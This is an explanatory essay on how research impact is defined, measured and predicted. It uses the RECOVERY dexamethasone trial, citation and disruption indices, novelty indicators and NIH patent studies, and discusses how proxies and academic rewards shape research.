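# Measuring and predicting the impact of research, and how academic rewards shape what gets studied

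## What research impact means and who has to estimate it

Research impact is the difference that a piece of research makes to later research or to the world outside it. Governments, charities and universities fund research in the hope that it will have an impact, but they have to commit the money before anyone knows what a project will yield. Researchers commit their time under the same uncertainty, and a doctoral student spends several years on the topic they pick. It therefore matters how well people can measure or predict impact. The rewards of academic life (publications, credit, jobs) matter too, because they influence which projects researchers choose.

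Writers don't agree on what "research impact" means. Belcher and Halliwell (2021), in *Conceptualizing the elements of research impact*, cite a review that found 108 definitions in 83 publications. Many writers separate an "outcome" from an "impact" by degree, using "impact" for changes that come later, last longer or are less direct. Belcher and Halliwell instead separate the steps by the kind of change, which makes it easier to tell where one ends and the next begins.

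### Output, outcome and impact

An output is something researchers produce themselves, such as a paper, dataset, method or piece of software. An outcome is a resulting change in what other people know, think or do. An impact, in the narrow sense, is a change in the condition of the world, such as in people's health or income or the quality of a river. Belcher and Halliwell call this a "realized benefit" and use "impact" for any change that research helps to cause. They point out that the change can be for the worse.

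The RECOVERY trial went through all three steps within a year. In March 2020, researchers led from the University of Oxford began testing possible COVID-19 treatments in British hospitals, randomly assigning which drug patients received on top of usual care. One was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals had used for many years. Knowlson and Torgerson (2020) report in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* that the team had enrolled 11,303 patients at 175 hospitals by 8 June. On 16 June the team announced that dexamethasone reduced deaths by about 36% among patients on ventilators and 18% among those receiving oxygen alone. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit. This finding was the output, and on the day of the announcement it had not yet helped anyone outside the trial.

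The outcome was a change in what doctors prescribed. UK guidelines changed the same day. Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, followed patients on oxygen in 237 UK hospitals and found that the share receiving a corticosteroid rose from 27.5% in the week before the announcement to 75–80% in January 2021. Patients over 70 were less likely to get the drug than younger ones, even after the researchers adjusted for how ill they were.

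The impact of the dexamethasone research was fewer deaths, but how many fewer has to be modelled because nobody can identify the patients who would otherwise have died. Águas, Mahdi and colleagues (2021), in *Potential health and economic impacts of dexamethasone treatment for patients with COVID-19*, projected infections for July to December 2020 and compared deaths if no patient received dexamethasone with deaths if every eligible patient did. The difference was about 12,000 lives in the UK, with a 90% interval from 4,250 to 27,000. Worldwide it was about 650,000, or 390,000 if the drug does nothing for patients who need oxygen and cannot get it. NHS England's *COVID treatment developed in the NHS saves a million lives* (2021) gives 22,000 lives saved in the UK and a million worldwide by March 2021. Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical trials and their impact on policy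 during COVID-19*, give a range of half a million to two million. Conditions for estimating impact are about as favourable here as they get, because the drug was tested in a large randomised trial and the outcome to count is death.

All of this is societal impact, meaning change outside research. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK government's periodic assessment of university research, counts only this kind as impact. Guidance from REF 2029 (2025) defines impact as an effect on the economy, society, culture, policy, health, the environment or quality of life "beyond academia". Academic impact is change in later research. With academic impact, outcome and impact are closely linked, because a method that other researchers adopt has already changed what they do and find. RECOVERY had academic impact too. Several other teams were running steroid trials at the time, and at least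 three of them stopped enrolling patients once they heard the result, according to *Efficacy and safety of systematic corticosteroids among severe COVID-19 patients*.

### Counterfactual impact

Those other trials raise the question of whether, and when, somebody else would have found the same thing if RECOVERY had never happened. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the research, and it can be far smaller than the observed impact.

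If a discovery is worth 100 units a year to the people who use it and stays in use for 20 years, its apparent impact is 2,000 units. But if a rival group would have made the same discovery two years later, the first group's work made a difference for only those two years, so its counterfactual impact is 200 units. It would still be 200 units if the discovery stayed in use for 200 years. In general, a discovery worth v a year that stays in use for T years has an apparent impact of v × T. If somebody else would have made it d years later, and d is shorter than T, its counterfactual impact is v × d.

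In practice, d is a guess. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival would have done the work two years later and a 50% chance that nobody else ever would have. The expected counterfactual impact is then half of 200 plus half of 2,000, or 1,100 units, and 1,000 of those come from the second case. The estimate depends almost entirely on the probability that nobody else would have done the work, which is usually the number people know least about.

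The same reasoning lowers the figures for dexamethasone. The estimate of 12,000 lives by Águas and colleagues assumes that treatment rose from none of the eligible patients to all of them. The hospital records show a rise from roughly a quarter to roughly three quarters. If the other steroids in those records work about as well, this difference alone would halve the estimate.

The impact of a finding also depends on how long it would have taken someone else to make it. Knowlson and Torgerson calculated that RECOVERY's finding saved about 260 lives in the first month after it was announced, when only about 6,980 COVID-19 patients entered UK hospitals. If a rival team had announced the same result in mid-July, the counterfactual impact in the UK would have been about 260 lives, even if many more patients took the drug in later years. If the rival had taken until the new year, it would have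 been thousands. Knowlson and Torgerson also estimate that if hospitals had recruited half of their eligible patients instead of 15%, the result could have come out on 9 April, near the height of the first wave, and the drug would have saved 2,880 lives by mid-July. The estimates of 260 and 2,880 are probably too high, because they assume that every hospital acted at once and that no patient was already on steroids.

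Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues (2025), in *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, estimated the monetary value of that lost time. They found that two extra research nurses at each hospital would have produced the result earlier, and that this would have been worth about £14 million to the health service after costs. Their model covers only one year, so it counts at most one year of life for each patient who survives, and the true figure is presumably much larger.

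There is little evidence on how long a rival trial would have needed to reach an answer. *Could Exogenous Insulin Ameliorate the Metabolic Dysfunction Induced by Glucocorticoids and COVID-19?* summarises a pooled analysis of seven steroid trials in critically ill patients. The odds ratio for death was 0.66, meaning that the odds of dying were a third lower with steroids. RECOVERY supplied 59% of the patients. Without them the ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.07. Since a ratio of 1 means no effect, the remaining trials could not show whether steroids reduced deaths. But those trials were small partly because their investigators stopped early after hearing RECOVERY's result, so nobody can observe when they would have reached an answer on their own.

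RECOVERY's other well-known finding, that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine does not help, shows how a study's apparent impact can differ from its counterfactual impact. In its submission to REF 2021, the previous round of the UK assessment, Oxford wrote that the trial's results from June 2020 "immediately transformed global clinical guidelines and practice". Yet figures collected by Glasziou and colleagues show that hydroxychloroquine use in the United States had already fallen from almost 50% of hospital patients in March to about 7% in May, a drop of which RECOVERY can have caused very little.

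Earlier work also deserves some of the credit. In its own account, Oxford calls its earlier research on running large, simple trials "essential" to RECOVERY's speed, and other people had developed dexamethasone long before. Reed et al., writing about how to provide evidence of impact, note that a single project or output is rarely the sole cause of an impact in any domain.

### How academic research runs

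Most university researchers depend on grants to pay for their work, including the wages of junior staff. A funder, usually a government agency or a charity, invites proposals, and other researchers in the field read and score them in a process called peer review. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asks reviewers to judge the methods, whether the team and its institution can carry them out, how novel the idea is, and how significant it would be if it succeeded. The funder then pays for the best-scoring proposals until the money runs out, though its staff may adjust the selection.

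Research goes through peer review again when it is finished. Researchers send a manuscript to a journal, whose editor asks a few specialists for comments and then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. In computer science, conferences with fixed deadlines fill much of the same role. Because review takes time, many researchers first post an unreviewed version, called a preprint. The RECOVERY team announced its result by press release a month before the reviewed paper appeared. Some scientists objected, but Knowlson and Torgerson found only trivial differences between the two versions and thought that waiting would have led to more than 200 additional deaths in the UK.

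Later papers cite the ones they draw on, and these citations are the raw material for most of the indicators of academic impact.

Academic careers depend on the same record. After a doctorate, a researcher typically spends some years in temporary posts and then competes for a permanent one. In the United States, this usually starts with a probationary post of about six years, after which the university either grants tenure or lets the person go. The university can end a tenured job only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. The committees that decide read lists of publications and grants, some of the papers, and letters from outside experts. By convention, whoever publishes a discovery first gets the credit, so two people who did the same work a month apart may have quite different records.

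### Who estimates impact, and when

People judge research either before it is done (ex ante) or after (ex post). Most decisions that shape research are ex ante.

The researcher choosing a project is the first person who has to estimate its impact. She knows her own skills, her preliminary results and the published literature, and often has a fair idea of whether the project will work. She knows much less about what rival groups are working on, which she would need to know to estimate the project's counterfactual impact.

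The funder sees a written proposal, the applicant's past record and the reviewers' opinions. *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (2018), a review of research on grant decisions, describes significance as the hardest NIH criterion to assess, because so much in science depends on luck and unforeseen obstacles. The funder can follow the projects it supports, but it learns little about how the projects it rejected would have turned out.

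A hiring or tenure committee has finished work to look at, so its judgement is partly ex post. But the decision is a forecast, because the university will employ someone for perhaps thirty years based on papers that are mostly only a few years old. Most of these papers have not yet had whatever effect they will have outside academia.

Governments can assess impact years after the research is done. The UK runs its Research Excellence Framework (REF) about every seven years, and slides from REF 2029 (2026) list accountability for public funds as one purpose of assessing impact. Universities submit case studies, each of which describes a change in the world and the research behind it. According to University of Warwick's *Impact Assessment in the Research Excellence Framework*, impact makes up 25% of the assessment in the 2029 round, research outputs 55%, and strategy, people and research environment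 20%. The impact must fall between August 2020 and July 2028, according to Ulster University, but the research may date back to January 2008. An assessor may therefore be judging a change that came up to twenty years after the work. Assessors can see much more than the funder did, but they can't see what would have happened without the research, and they see only the cases that universities chose to submit.

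### Proxies, Goodhart's law and heavy tails

Since none of these people can observe counterfactual impact, they use proxies, which are countable things that stand in for what they care about. For example, a committee might count papers because it cannot count contributions to knowledge. NIH's *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) acknowledges that current measures of scientific success "rely heavily" on individual researchers' publication counts and citations, whereas the agency's mission is longer and healthier lives. It asks the public for indicators closer to that mission.

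Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to become a worse guide once people are rewarded for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Suppose the researchers in a department who write more papers also tend to learn more, and the department starts paying a bonus per paper. Some will do more research, but others will split one study into three papers, which adds nothing to knowledge. Even if nobody cheats, the number of papers becomes a worse measure of how much a person has found out than it was before the bonus.

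A heavy-tailed distribution is a spread of outcomes in which a few very large values make up much of the total. Wealth is distributed this way, but height is not, since the tallest person in a room of a hundred adds little to the group's combined height. Suppose a hundred research projects together produce 1,000 units of impact, with 900 from a single project and about one from each of the rest. The average is 10 units, but 99 of the projects fall far below it. An evaluator who draws ten projects at random has a 90% chance of missing the 900-unit project, and would then estimate the programme's value at about a tenth of the true figure.

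COVID-19 trials may have been such a case. Glasziou and colleagues counted more than 8,000 randomised trials on record by early 2022, of which about 17% had reported results. Their estimate of half a million to two million lives saved comes from the dexamethasone arm of one trial. But they found that few researchers had published estimates of what the other treatments achieved, so dexamethasone's share of the trials' total benefit is unknown.

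## Measuring finished research with citations and related indicators

Researchers who check whether grant reviewers chose well usually judge the finished work by its publications and citations, as in 69% of the 48 such studies that *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* covers. Universities often judge people the same way. *Success in academia is more than a citation count* (Miles, 2026) lists citations, publication counts, the journal impact factor and the h-index as the indicators academics have long relied on. All four are proxies for academic impact and leave out most societal impact. For example, a doctor who changes a prescription because of a paper doesn't cite it.

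### From a list of papers to a score

An evaluator first chooses what to measure: a paper, a person or an institution. A person's score depends on how the evaluator divides credit among co-authors. If a paper has 100 authors and 200 citations, full counting gives each author 200 citations and fractional counting gives each author two. If an author has since changed universities, the paper could count for the university where she did the work or for the one that employs her now.

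Papers collect citations for decades, so a fair comparison counts each paper's citations over the same number of years. A short time window allows earlier assessment but undercounts citations to work that other researchers recognise late.

The evaluator then needs a comparison group, because cell biologists cite far more papers than mathematicians do, and review articles usually attract more citations than reports of single experiments. The field-normalised citation score is a paper's citations divided by the average for papers of the same field, type and year, so a score of 1 is average. The score depends on how the evaluator defines the field. A paper on statistical methods for genetics could be well above average among statistics papers but below average among genetics papers.

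The last choice is which indicator to use. Suppose three researchers each published five articles in 2021, and we count citations up to the end of 2025. Ana is a mathematician. In her field, the average article from 2021 has 4 citations, and the most-cited tenth have at least 10. Ben and Carla are cell biologists. In their field, the average is 20, and the most-cited tenth have at least 45.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
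|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to each paper | 24, 6, 4, 4, 2 | 30, 22, 20, 16, 12 | 160, 10, 5, 3, 2 |
| Total citations | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| Average field-normalised score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Top-10% share | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| h-index | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The top-10% share is the proportion of a person's papers that are among the most-cited 10% of papers of the same field, type and year. The h-index is the largest number h such that the person has h papers with at least h citations each. Ana has four papers with at least 4 citations each, but not five with at least 5, so her h-index is 4.

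In the table, Carla has the most citations, Ben the highest h-index, and Ana the highest field-normalised score. Carla's position depends on a single paper, without which her average normalised score would drop from 1.8 to 0.25. Her h-index would be 3 whether that paper had 160 citations or 16,000. If impact is heavy-tailed, the h-index therefore gives almost no weight to the papers with the most impact. An average does give them weight, but for someone with five papers it mostly measures whether one of them was highly cited.

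The journal impact factor is an average of citations per article. Its 2023 value is the number of citations made in 2023 to anything the journal published in 2021 and 2022, divided by the number of articles it published in those two years. Suppose a small journal published only Carla's most-cited paper and Ben's four least-cited ones in that period. In 2023, Carla's paper received 45 citations and Ben's received 5, 4, 4 and 2. The impact factor is 60 divided by 5, or 12, although none of Ben's papers received more than 5 citations. A committee that judges Ben by the journal's impact factor gives him credit for Carla's citations.

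Committees do this anyway, partly because the impact factor is available on the day a paper comes out, before the paper has any citations. The New Republic's *Science Is Suffering Because of Peer Review's Big Problems* describes the impact factor as the main thing that gives a publication its initial weight with a hiring committee. Vivian Li, a group leader at the Francis Crick Institute in London, says in Technology Networks' *Should "Success" in Science Be Measured Differently?* that journal-based metrics still heavily influence how institutions assess research, despite a well-known declaration against the practice.

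The choice of indicator can also change the answer to a research question. Several studies of grants from one NIH institute divided the resulting citations by the dollars spent and found no correlation with reviewers' scores. *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* reports that other researchers found a moderate correlation when they reanalysed NIH data without dividing citations by budget.

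### What citations capture

One way to test citations is to compare them with the judgement of experts who have read the papers. Mike Thelwall and colleagues did this in *In which fields do citations indicate research quality?* (2023), using scores that assessors gave to 87,739 articles in the UK's REF 2021. Field-normalised citations correlated positively with the scores in every field, but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5. No field had a citation count above which every article was excellent.

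These correlations could be too low or too high. Universities submit what they think is their best work, which narrows the range of quality and weakens any correlation. But assessors in some fields, including medicine, had citation data, which may have pulled their scores towards the citation counts. Even with a correlation of 0.5, estimates of an individual paper's quality from its citations can be far off, though errors partly cancel when an evaluator averages over hundreds of papers.

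Some of the disagreement comes from authors' reasons for citing a paper. They may want to criticise it or acknowledge a colleague, or they may cite it because everyone else does. The 1998 paper in *The Lancet* that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism has more than a thousand citations, most of them critical. *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* notes that citation counts also depend on the number of co-authors, the prestige of the journal and whether the results were positive. It quotes two critics who argue that authors often choose a paper for its "rhetorical utility", and that "exaggerated or invalid results" often get more citations. If they are right, some of the error is systematic, and averaging over more papers won't remove it.

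The h-index can also be tested against prizes. Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, compared researchers' h-indices with scientific awards in four fields and found that the correlation had declined substantially. They connect the decline to changes in authorship. The standard h-index gives every member of a thousand-person collaboration full credit for a paper's citations, whatever each person contributed. A version that divides citations among the authors correlated better with awards. Awards are an imperfect standard too, since prize committees can see citation counts.

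Even a citation that reflects real use doesn't show whether the paper contained anything new. Demes (2026) argues in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* that citations are a reasonable proxy for usefulness, but that funders who want novel research have had no widely trusted way to measure novelty at scale. Researchers have tried to measure it by checking whether later authors stopped citing the older work, or by examining what the paper itself combined.

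### The disruption index

The disruption index, or CD index, measures how far a paper replaced the work it built on. It is based on the expectation that later authors will cite a paper without its sources if it opened a new direction, and along with its sources if it added to an existing line of work.

To calculate the index for a given paper, called the focal paper, an analyst takes the papers published in the following years, usually five, and counts:

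- F, the papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references
- B, the papers that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references
- R, the papers that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper

The index is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1, when everyone who cites the focal paper also cites its sources, to 1, when nobody cites the sources. Suppose 7 papers cite only the focal paper, 3 cite both it and its sources, and 10 cite only the sources. The index is (7 − 3) / (7 + 3 + 10), or 0.2. If the focal paper had also cited a famous textbook that 180 other papers cite, the last count would be 190 and the index would be 0.02, even though the focal paper had the same effect on the people who used it. Many papers cite something famous, which helps explain why scores cluster near zero, as The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists find a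 new way to detect scientific breakthroughs* reports.

The index also fails when two groups make a discovery at the same time. On 11 November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle, now called the J/ψ meson. Their papers appeared in the same issue of a journal and cited each other. A later paper that cites both therefore cites the focal paper and one of its references, which adds to B. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the mutual citation moved the two papers from the top 4% of disruption scores to the bottom 1%.

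Munjung Kim, Sadamori Kojaku and Yong-Yeol Ahn designed an alternative to deal with this. They trained a model on the citations among more than 55 million papers and patents. The model gives each paper one position based on the work it draws on and another based on the work that draws on it, and the distance between the two is the paper's disruption score. Both 1974 papers rank in the top 7%. The Brighter Side of News reports that the new score was more strongly associated than the CD index with 302 Nobel Prize-winning papers and 278 milestone papers chosen by the American Physical Society. However, the new score is harder to check than the CD index, which anyone with a list of citations can recompute by hand.

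### Has science become less disruptive?

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average CD index had been falling for decades. They analyzed almost 45 million papers going back to 1945 and 3.9 million patents going back to 1980.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that the decline comes mostly from missing data. If a database has no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the paper scores 1 as soon as anybody cites it. Suppose that 10% of the records from 1945 lack references and score 1, while every other paper scores 0. The average is then 0.1. If only 1% of the records from 2010 lack references, the average falls by 90%, to 0.01, solely because fewer records are missing references.

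Holst and colleagues found that the original charts omitted 972,161 papers with a score of 1 because of a bug in plotting software, although the averages included them. In SciSciNet, an open database the team used in place of the commercial Web of Science, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. Such papers made up a shrinking share over time, and removing them made the decline disappear for papers and shrink for patents. When the team looked up 100 of these papers, 93 did contain references.

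Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that SciSciNet is an unusually bad dataset for testing this. It has about three times as many papers without references as the data they used, and they estimate that 20% of the matched records are not research. They found 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, Park and colleagues found 48 in Web of Science, which correctly recorded the references of 45.

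In the SciSciNet data, they also removed every paper without references and still found that the average paper fell by 15.5 percentile points in disruptiveness between 1945 and 2010. Team size rose by 28 percentile points over the same period. They then applied their critics' statistical model, which adjusts for papers without references, to the Web of Science data and found that the disruptiveness index fell by 0.082. For comparison, an average paper scores 0.040 and an average Nobel-winning paper scores 0.131.

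The percentile figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because when most scores are close to zero, a tiny change in a paper's score can move it past many others. Statistical significance, which Park and colleagues emphasise, is also limited evidence with more than 20 million papers. The fall of 0.082 is stronger evidence, since it is large on the index's own scale and comes from the better database, but it depends on a model with many adjustments. Holst and colleagues read the predictions of a similar model on SciSciNet as showing no decline for papers, while Park and colleagues point out that its coefficients do show one.

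Another possible explanation is that reference lists have grown longer. An author who cites 60 papers is more likely than one who cites 15 to include something the focal paper also cited, which raises B. Both sides tested for such effects by shuffling citations at random while keeping the number each paper gives and receives. Holst and colleagues found that the index declines in the shuffled data too. Park and colleagues answer that this is expected because shuffling largely preserves R. They found that a version of the index without R stayed flat in the shuffled data and fell in the real data.

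The two teams still disagree about papers, but both find some decline for patents. Park and colleagues count nearly 100 studies that report falling disruptiveness, including some that analyse text instead of citations. Missing references probably explain part of the original result but seem unlikely to explain all of it. Outsiders can't easily determine how much, because licensing rules kept the paper-level Web of Science data out of the public files.

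Researchers continue to draw conclusions from SciSciNet. ERR Novaator's *Kogenud teadlaste avastused jäävad ajale harvem jalgu* reports on a study of 206,000 scientific careers, which found that older scientists overturn existing work less often, but the new directions they open last longer. The researchers acknowledge that the indices used to measure this may not always capture real novelty.

### Scoring novelty from unusual combinations

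A novelty indicator can be calculated on the day a paper is published because it uses only the paper and earlier work, whereas the disruption index requires years of later citations. The best-known kind of novelty indicator, which Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced in 2013, is based on the idea that new work often combines knowledge that people rarely put together.

To score a paper's novelty, an analyst lists the journals in its references and forms every possible pair, so four journals make six pairs. For each pair, she compares the number of papers that cite both journals with the number expected if citations were spread at random. If chance would produce 50 papers that cite both a robotics journal and a physiology journal, and only 5 exist, the pair is rare. A paper with very rare pairs gets a high novelty score. Because the score uses only the references, a large drug trial that cites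 other drug trials will look conventional whatever it finds.

*State of the Art of Novelty Indicators* (Shibayama, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several indicators against what authors said about their own papers. The survey, which had 2,226 responses (a response rate of 9.3%), covered whether the paper had created, discovered or explained something new, whether other work could replace it, and how it related to existing debates. For one version of the journal-pair indicator, a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the author called the paper novel by 1.17. For a paper with a 50% chance of being called novel, that raises the chance to about 54%. Uzzi's version did worse, with an odds ratio of 1.06 that could easily be due to chance. Both versions were better at identifying papers that authors considered hard to replace.

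A measure of how much a paper's text differs from earlier papers performed best on novelty itself, at 1.33. Indicators that use later citations had no clear advantage, and the indicators in general did poorly at detecting papers that contradict the mainstream view. Shibayama and colleagues recommend using several indicators and applying them to groups of papers, not single ones. Authors may overrate their own work, and the few who answered may differ from those who didn't.

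The ranking of indicators also depends on the test. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) cites earlier research that tested indicators against tags, such as "New Finding" and "Technical advance", that experts gave to recommended biomedical papers. Uzzi's indicator outperformed two others in that research, including the version that did better with Shibayama's authors. The order changed again when Shibayama and colleagues paired Nobel laureates' papers with others from the same journal and year. The disruption index separated them most strongly, with an odds ratio of 6.7 against 1.4 for journal pairs. They regard this as a weak test of novelty, and an indicator that can identify a Nobel-winning paper may still be useless for telling ordinary papers apart.

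### The Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge

In September 2025, the UK Metascience Unit, a government body that studies how research works, launched a larger test, a competition called the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge. Its organisers thought that few people used novelty indicators because nobody had validated them at scale and across fields. *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project* (Anajama, 2026) reports that more than 41,000 experts rated the novelty of 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines. Thirty teams then tried to predict the ratings without seeing them.

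The winner, announced in June 2026, was LENS, from the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich. LENS uses a language model to read a paper and some of the works it cites, and to reconstruct what researchers knew and didn't know when the paper appeared. It then collects and weighs arguments for and against the paper's novelty. It produces a score from 0 to 100, an interval showing how uncertain the score is, and a written justification. The team received £300,000 to develop it further.

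LENS came closest to the experts, but neither Anajama nor the team's announcement, *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026), gives a figure for how close. Ben Steyn of the Metascience Unit says software can detect expert consensus more reliably than a given human can. This may well be true, but a single human is easy to beat if experts disagree a lot, and the challenge's designer, Sarah Otner, describes the raters as "noisy, disagreeable humans". Unless many experts rated several papers, each paper had little more than one rater on average. One person's rating is a poor measure of what the field would think, so even a perfect indicator would have matched the ratings only roughly.

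A close match could also come from something other than novelty. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) tested novelty tools against the scores that reviewers gave to papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. One tool based on a language model did well on a sample of papers that reviewers agreed were high or low in novelty, but nearly all the low-novelty papers in that sample had also been rejected. Among accepted papers alone, no tool had a correlation above 0.15 with the reviewers' scores, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The tool was probably measuring how good the papers were, and good papers also tend to be novel. This problem should be smaller in the challenge, which used published papers, but experts who like a paper may still call it novel.

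The wording of an abstract may also affect the score ChatGPT gives an article. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, had ChatGPT score 99,245 articles from REF 2021 and searched the abstracts for 282 phrases that claim novelty. Articles with such phrases in their abstracts got higher average scores in all four of the REF's main subject groups. In 30 of 34 fields, the gap was wider for originality than for rigour or significance. Papers that claim to be novel may really be more novel, so this doesn't prove that the phrases raised the scores, but if they did, authors could get higher scores by adding a sentence that claims novelty.

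OpenAlex, a free database of research publications, is now considering whether to publish a novelty score based on the Jülich method. Demes, who is running the consultation, points out that the method has so far been validated only on journal articles, that researchers could more easily tailor their papers to a fully public method, and that people could misuse the score to judge individuals. The Jülich team holds that a score people could game, or one that disadvantaged some fields or languages without anyone noticing, would be worse than no score.

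## Tracing research to medicines, policy and economic growth

Evaluators need evidence beyond citations and novelty scores to tell whether a paper did any good outside academia. They follow the records that connect grants to products, ask universities to write up their successes, or compare a whole economy's growth with its research spending.

### From grants to patents

The path from biomedical research to medicines is unusually well documented. Researchers name the grant that paid for their work when they publish it. Companies that apply for a patent list earlier work, including scientific papers. In the United States, drug makers also report the patents on many of their drugs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. An analyst can therefore start with a grant, find the papers that acknowledge it, then the patents that cite those papers, and then the drugs that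 those patents protect.

These links alone don't show that the money made a difference, because NIH tends to put more money into promising areas, where companies would probably file more patents anyway. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2015), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues therefore looked for variation in funding that was unrelated to how promising an area was.

NIH's rules create some differences in funding that are unrelated to how promising a research area is. Most NIH institutes cover a group of diseases and have their own budgets. But the committees that score applications cover areas of science, and one committee may serve several institutes. Because some committees score more generously than others, NIH ranks each application against those that the same committee reviewed. Each institute then funds applications in rank order until its money runs out.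 Suppose two equally good applications on cancer go to different committees, and one committee also receives many strong applications on diabetes. The cancer application there will rank lower and may miss out, for reasons unrelated to cancer research. Differences like this let the economists separate the effect of the money from the promise of the area.

Azoulay and colleagues estimate in a working paper that an extra $10 million of NIH funding leads to a net increase of 2.3 patents held by drug and biotechnology companies. *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), NBER's summary of the paper, gives 3.1, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

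A patent is also only a proxy for a benefit. Some patents protect drugs that earn billions, but many earn nothing. The economists estimate a range for what the extra patents are worth to the companies that own them, but a drug can be worth far more to patients than to the company, or less if an older drug works just as well.

Grants for basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a particular use, seem to lead to patents about as often as grants for applied research. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) describes a later study in which Li, Azoulay and Sampat found no significant difference between the two. A funder who wants patents therefore has little reason to avoid basic research, at least in biomedicine.

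### Which drugs depended on grants that a smaller NIH would have cut?

In 2025, after the Trump administration proposed cutting NIH's budget by about 40%, Azoulay, Li and Sampat returned to the subject with the economist Matt Clancy in a *Science* study of what would have happened if NIH had been 40% smaller. They used peer review scores to identify the bottom 40% of the grants NIH made from 1980 to 2007, which they call "at-risk" grants (Clancy, *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*). They then examined the patents on 557 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2023 (Good Science Project, *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?*, 2025).

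They counted two kinds of link. A patent may cite a paper that NIH funded, or it may state that NIH money supported the invention itself, as US law requires when that is the case. Particle.news' *Science Study Links Over Half of New Drugs to NIH Research* gives the shares:

| | Any NIH grant | At-risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| Patents cite research the grant funded | 59.4% of drugs | 51.4% of drugs |
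| Patents state that the grant supported the invention | 7.1% of drugs | 2.5% of drugs |

The figure of 51.4%, or about 286 drugs, got most of the attention. Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut* lists the leukaemia drug Gleevec and the HIV drug Truvada among the drugs for which the lost science would have been "crucial". In *"What if" scenario reveals the impact of a drastically smaller NIH*, Beckwith (2025) writes that roughly half of approved drugs "rely on" publications from such grants. The economists, quoted in MIT News, claim only "extensive connections".

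The weaker wording is right because a company may cite a paper as background, or to explain how its own invention differs. Even if the inventors used the finding, another funder might have paid for the work, or another laboratory might have made the same discovery a little later, in which case losing the grant would only have delayed the drug.

The figure is also high partly because a single link is enough for a drug to count. Suppose the patents on a drug cite research from four NIH grants, and each grant has a 40% chance of being at risk. The chance that at least one is at risk is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Among drugs with any citation link to NIH, the share linked to an at-risk grant was 51.4 / 59.4, which is also 87%. So we would expect about this result if companies drew on low-scoring and high-scoring grants equally often and a typical drug had four links. That would still be an argument against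 the cut, since the low-scoring grants would be no less useful than the others, but it doesn't mean that half of all drugs would have been lost.

The statements of direct support are better evidence of dependence, but they cover only about 40 drugs, 14 of them with at-risk grants. They also miss every drug that a company developed with its own money after reading about an NIH-funded discovery. The share of drugs that depended on at-risk grants is probably between 2.5% and 51.4%. It could be higher, because patents don't record a chemist's training on an NIH grant, or a discovery that reached the inventors through a chain of other papers. Particle.news also notes that the study leaves out vaccines, diagnostic tests, devices and biologics, which are drugs made from living cells.

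### Impact case studies in the UK

Changes in the law rarely come with a list of the papers behind them, so evaluators often rely on written accounts of how research affected policy, culture or public services. According to REF 2021's *What is REF impact?*, British universities submitted 6,781 of these accounts, called impact case studies, to the last REF.

REF 2029 guidance, first issued in December 2025, requires a university's research to have made a "distinct and material contribution" to the impact, meaning that without the research the impact would not have happened or would have been much smaller. If a minister follows an academic's advice, the university can't claim the new policy on that basis alone. It has to show that the advice, or the academic's appointment as an adviser, was based at least partly on research done at the university.

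The text can run to 2,200 words, with about 1,500 of them on the impact. The university may also list up to six pieces of research and ten outside sources that could confirm its claims, such as a government report or a letter from a company. An expert panel then grades the reach and significance of the impact from the text alone. The outside sources are checked only if the case is audited. If the panel decides that the research made no distinct and material contribution, it grades the case as unclassified, the lowest grade.

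This makes the counterfactual test hard to apply. Panel members see one account, written by the university that benefits from a high grade, and nobody has to estimate when someone else would have done the research. To judge Oxford's claim about RECOVERY and hydroxychloroquine, for example, a panel member would have needed to know that American doctors had mostly stopped using the drug before the result came out.

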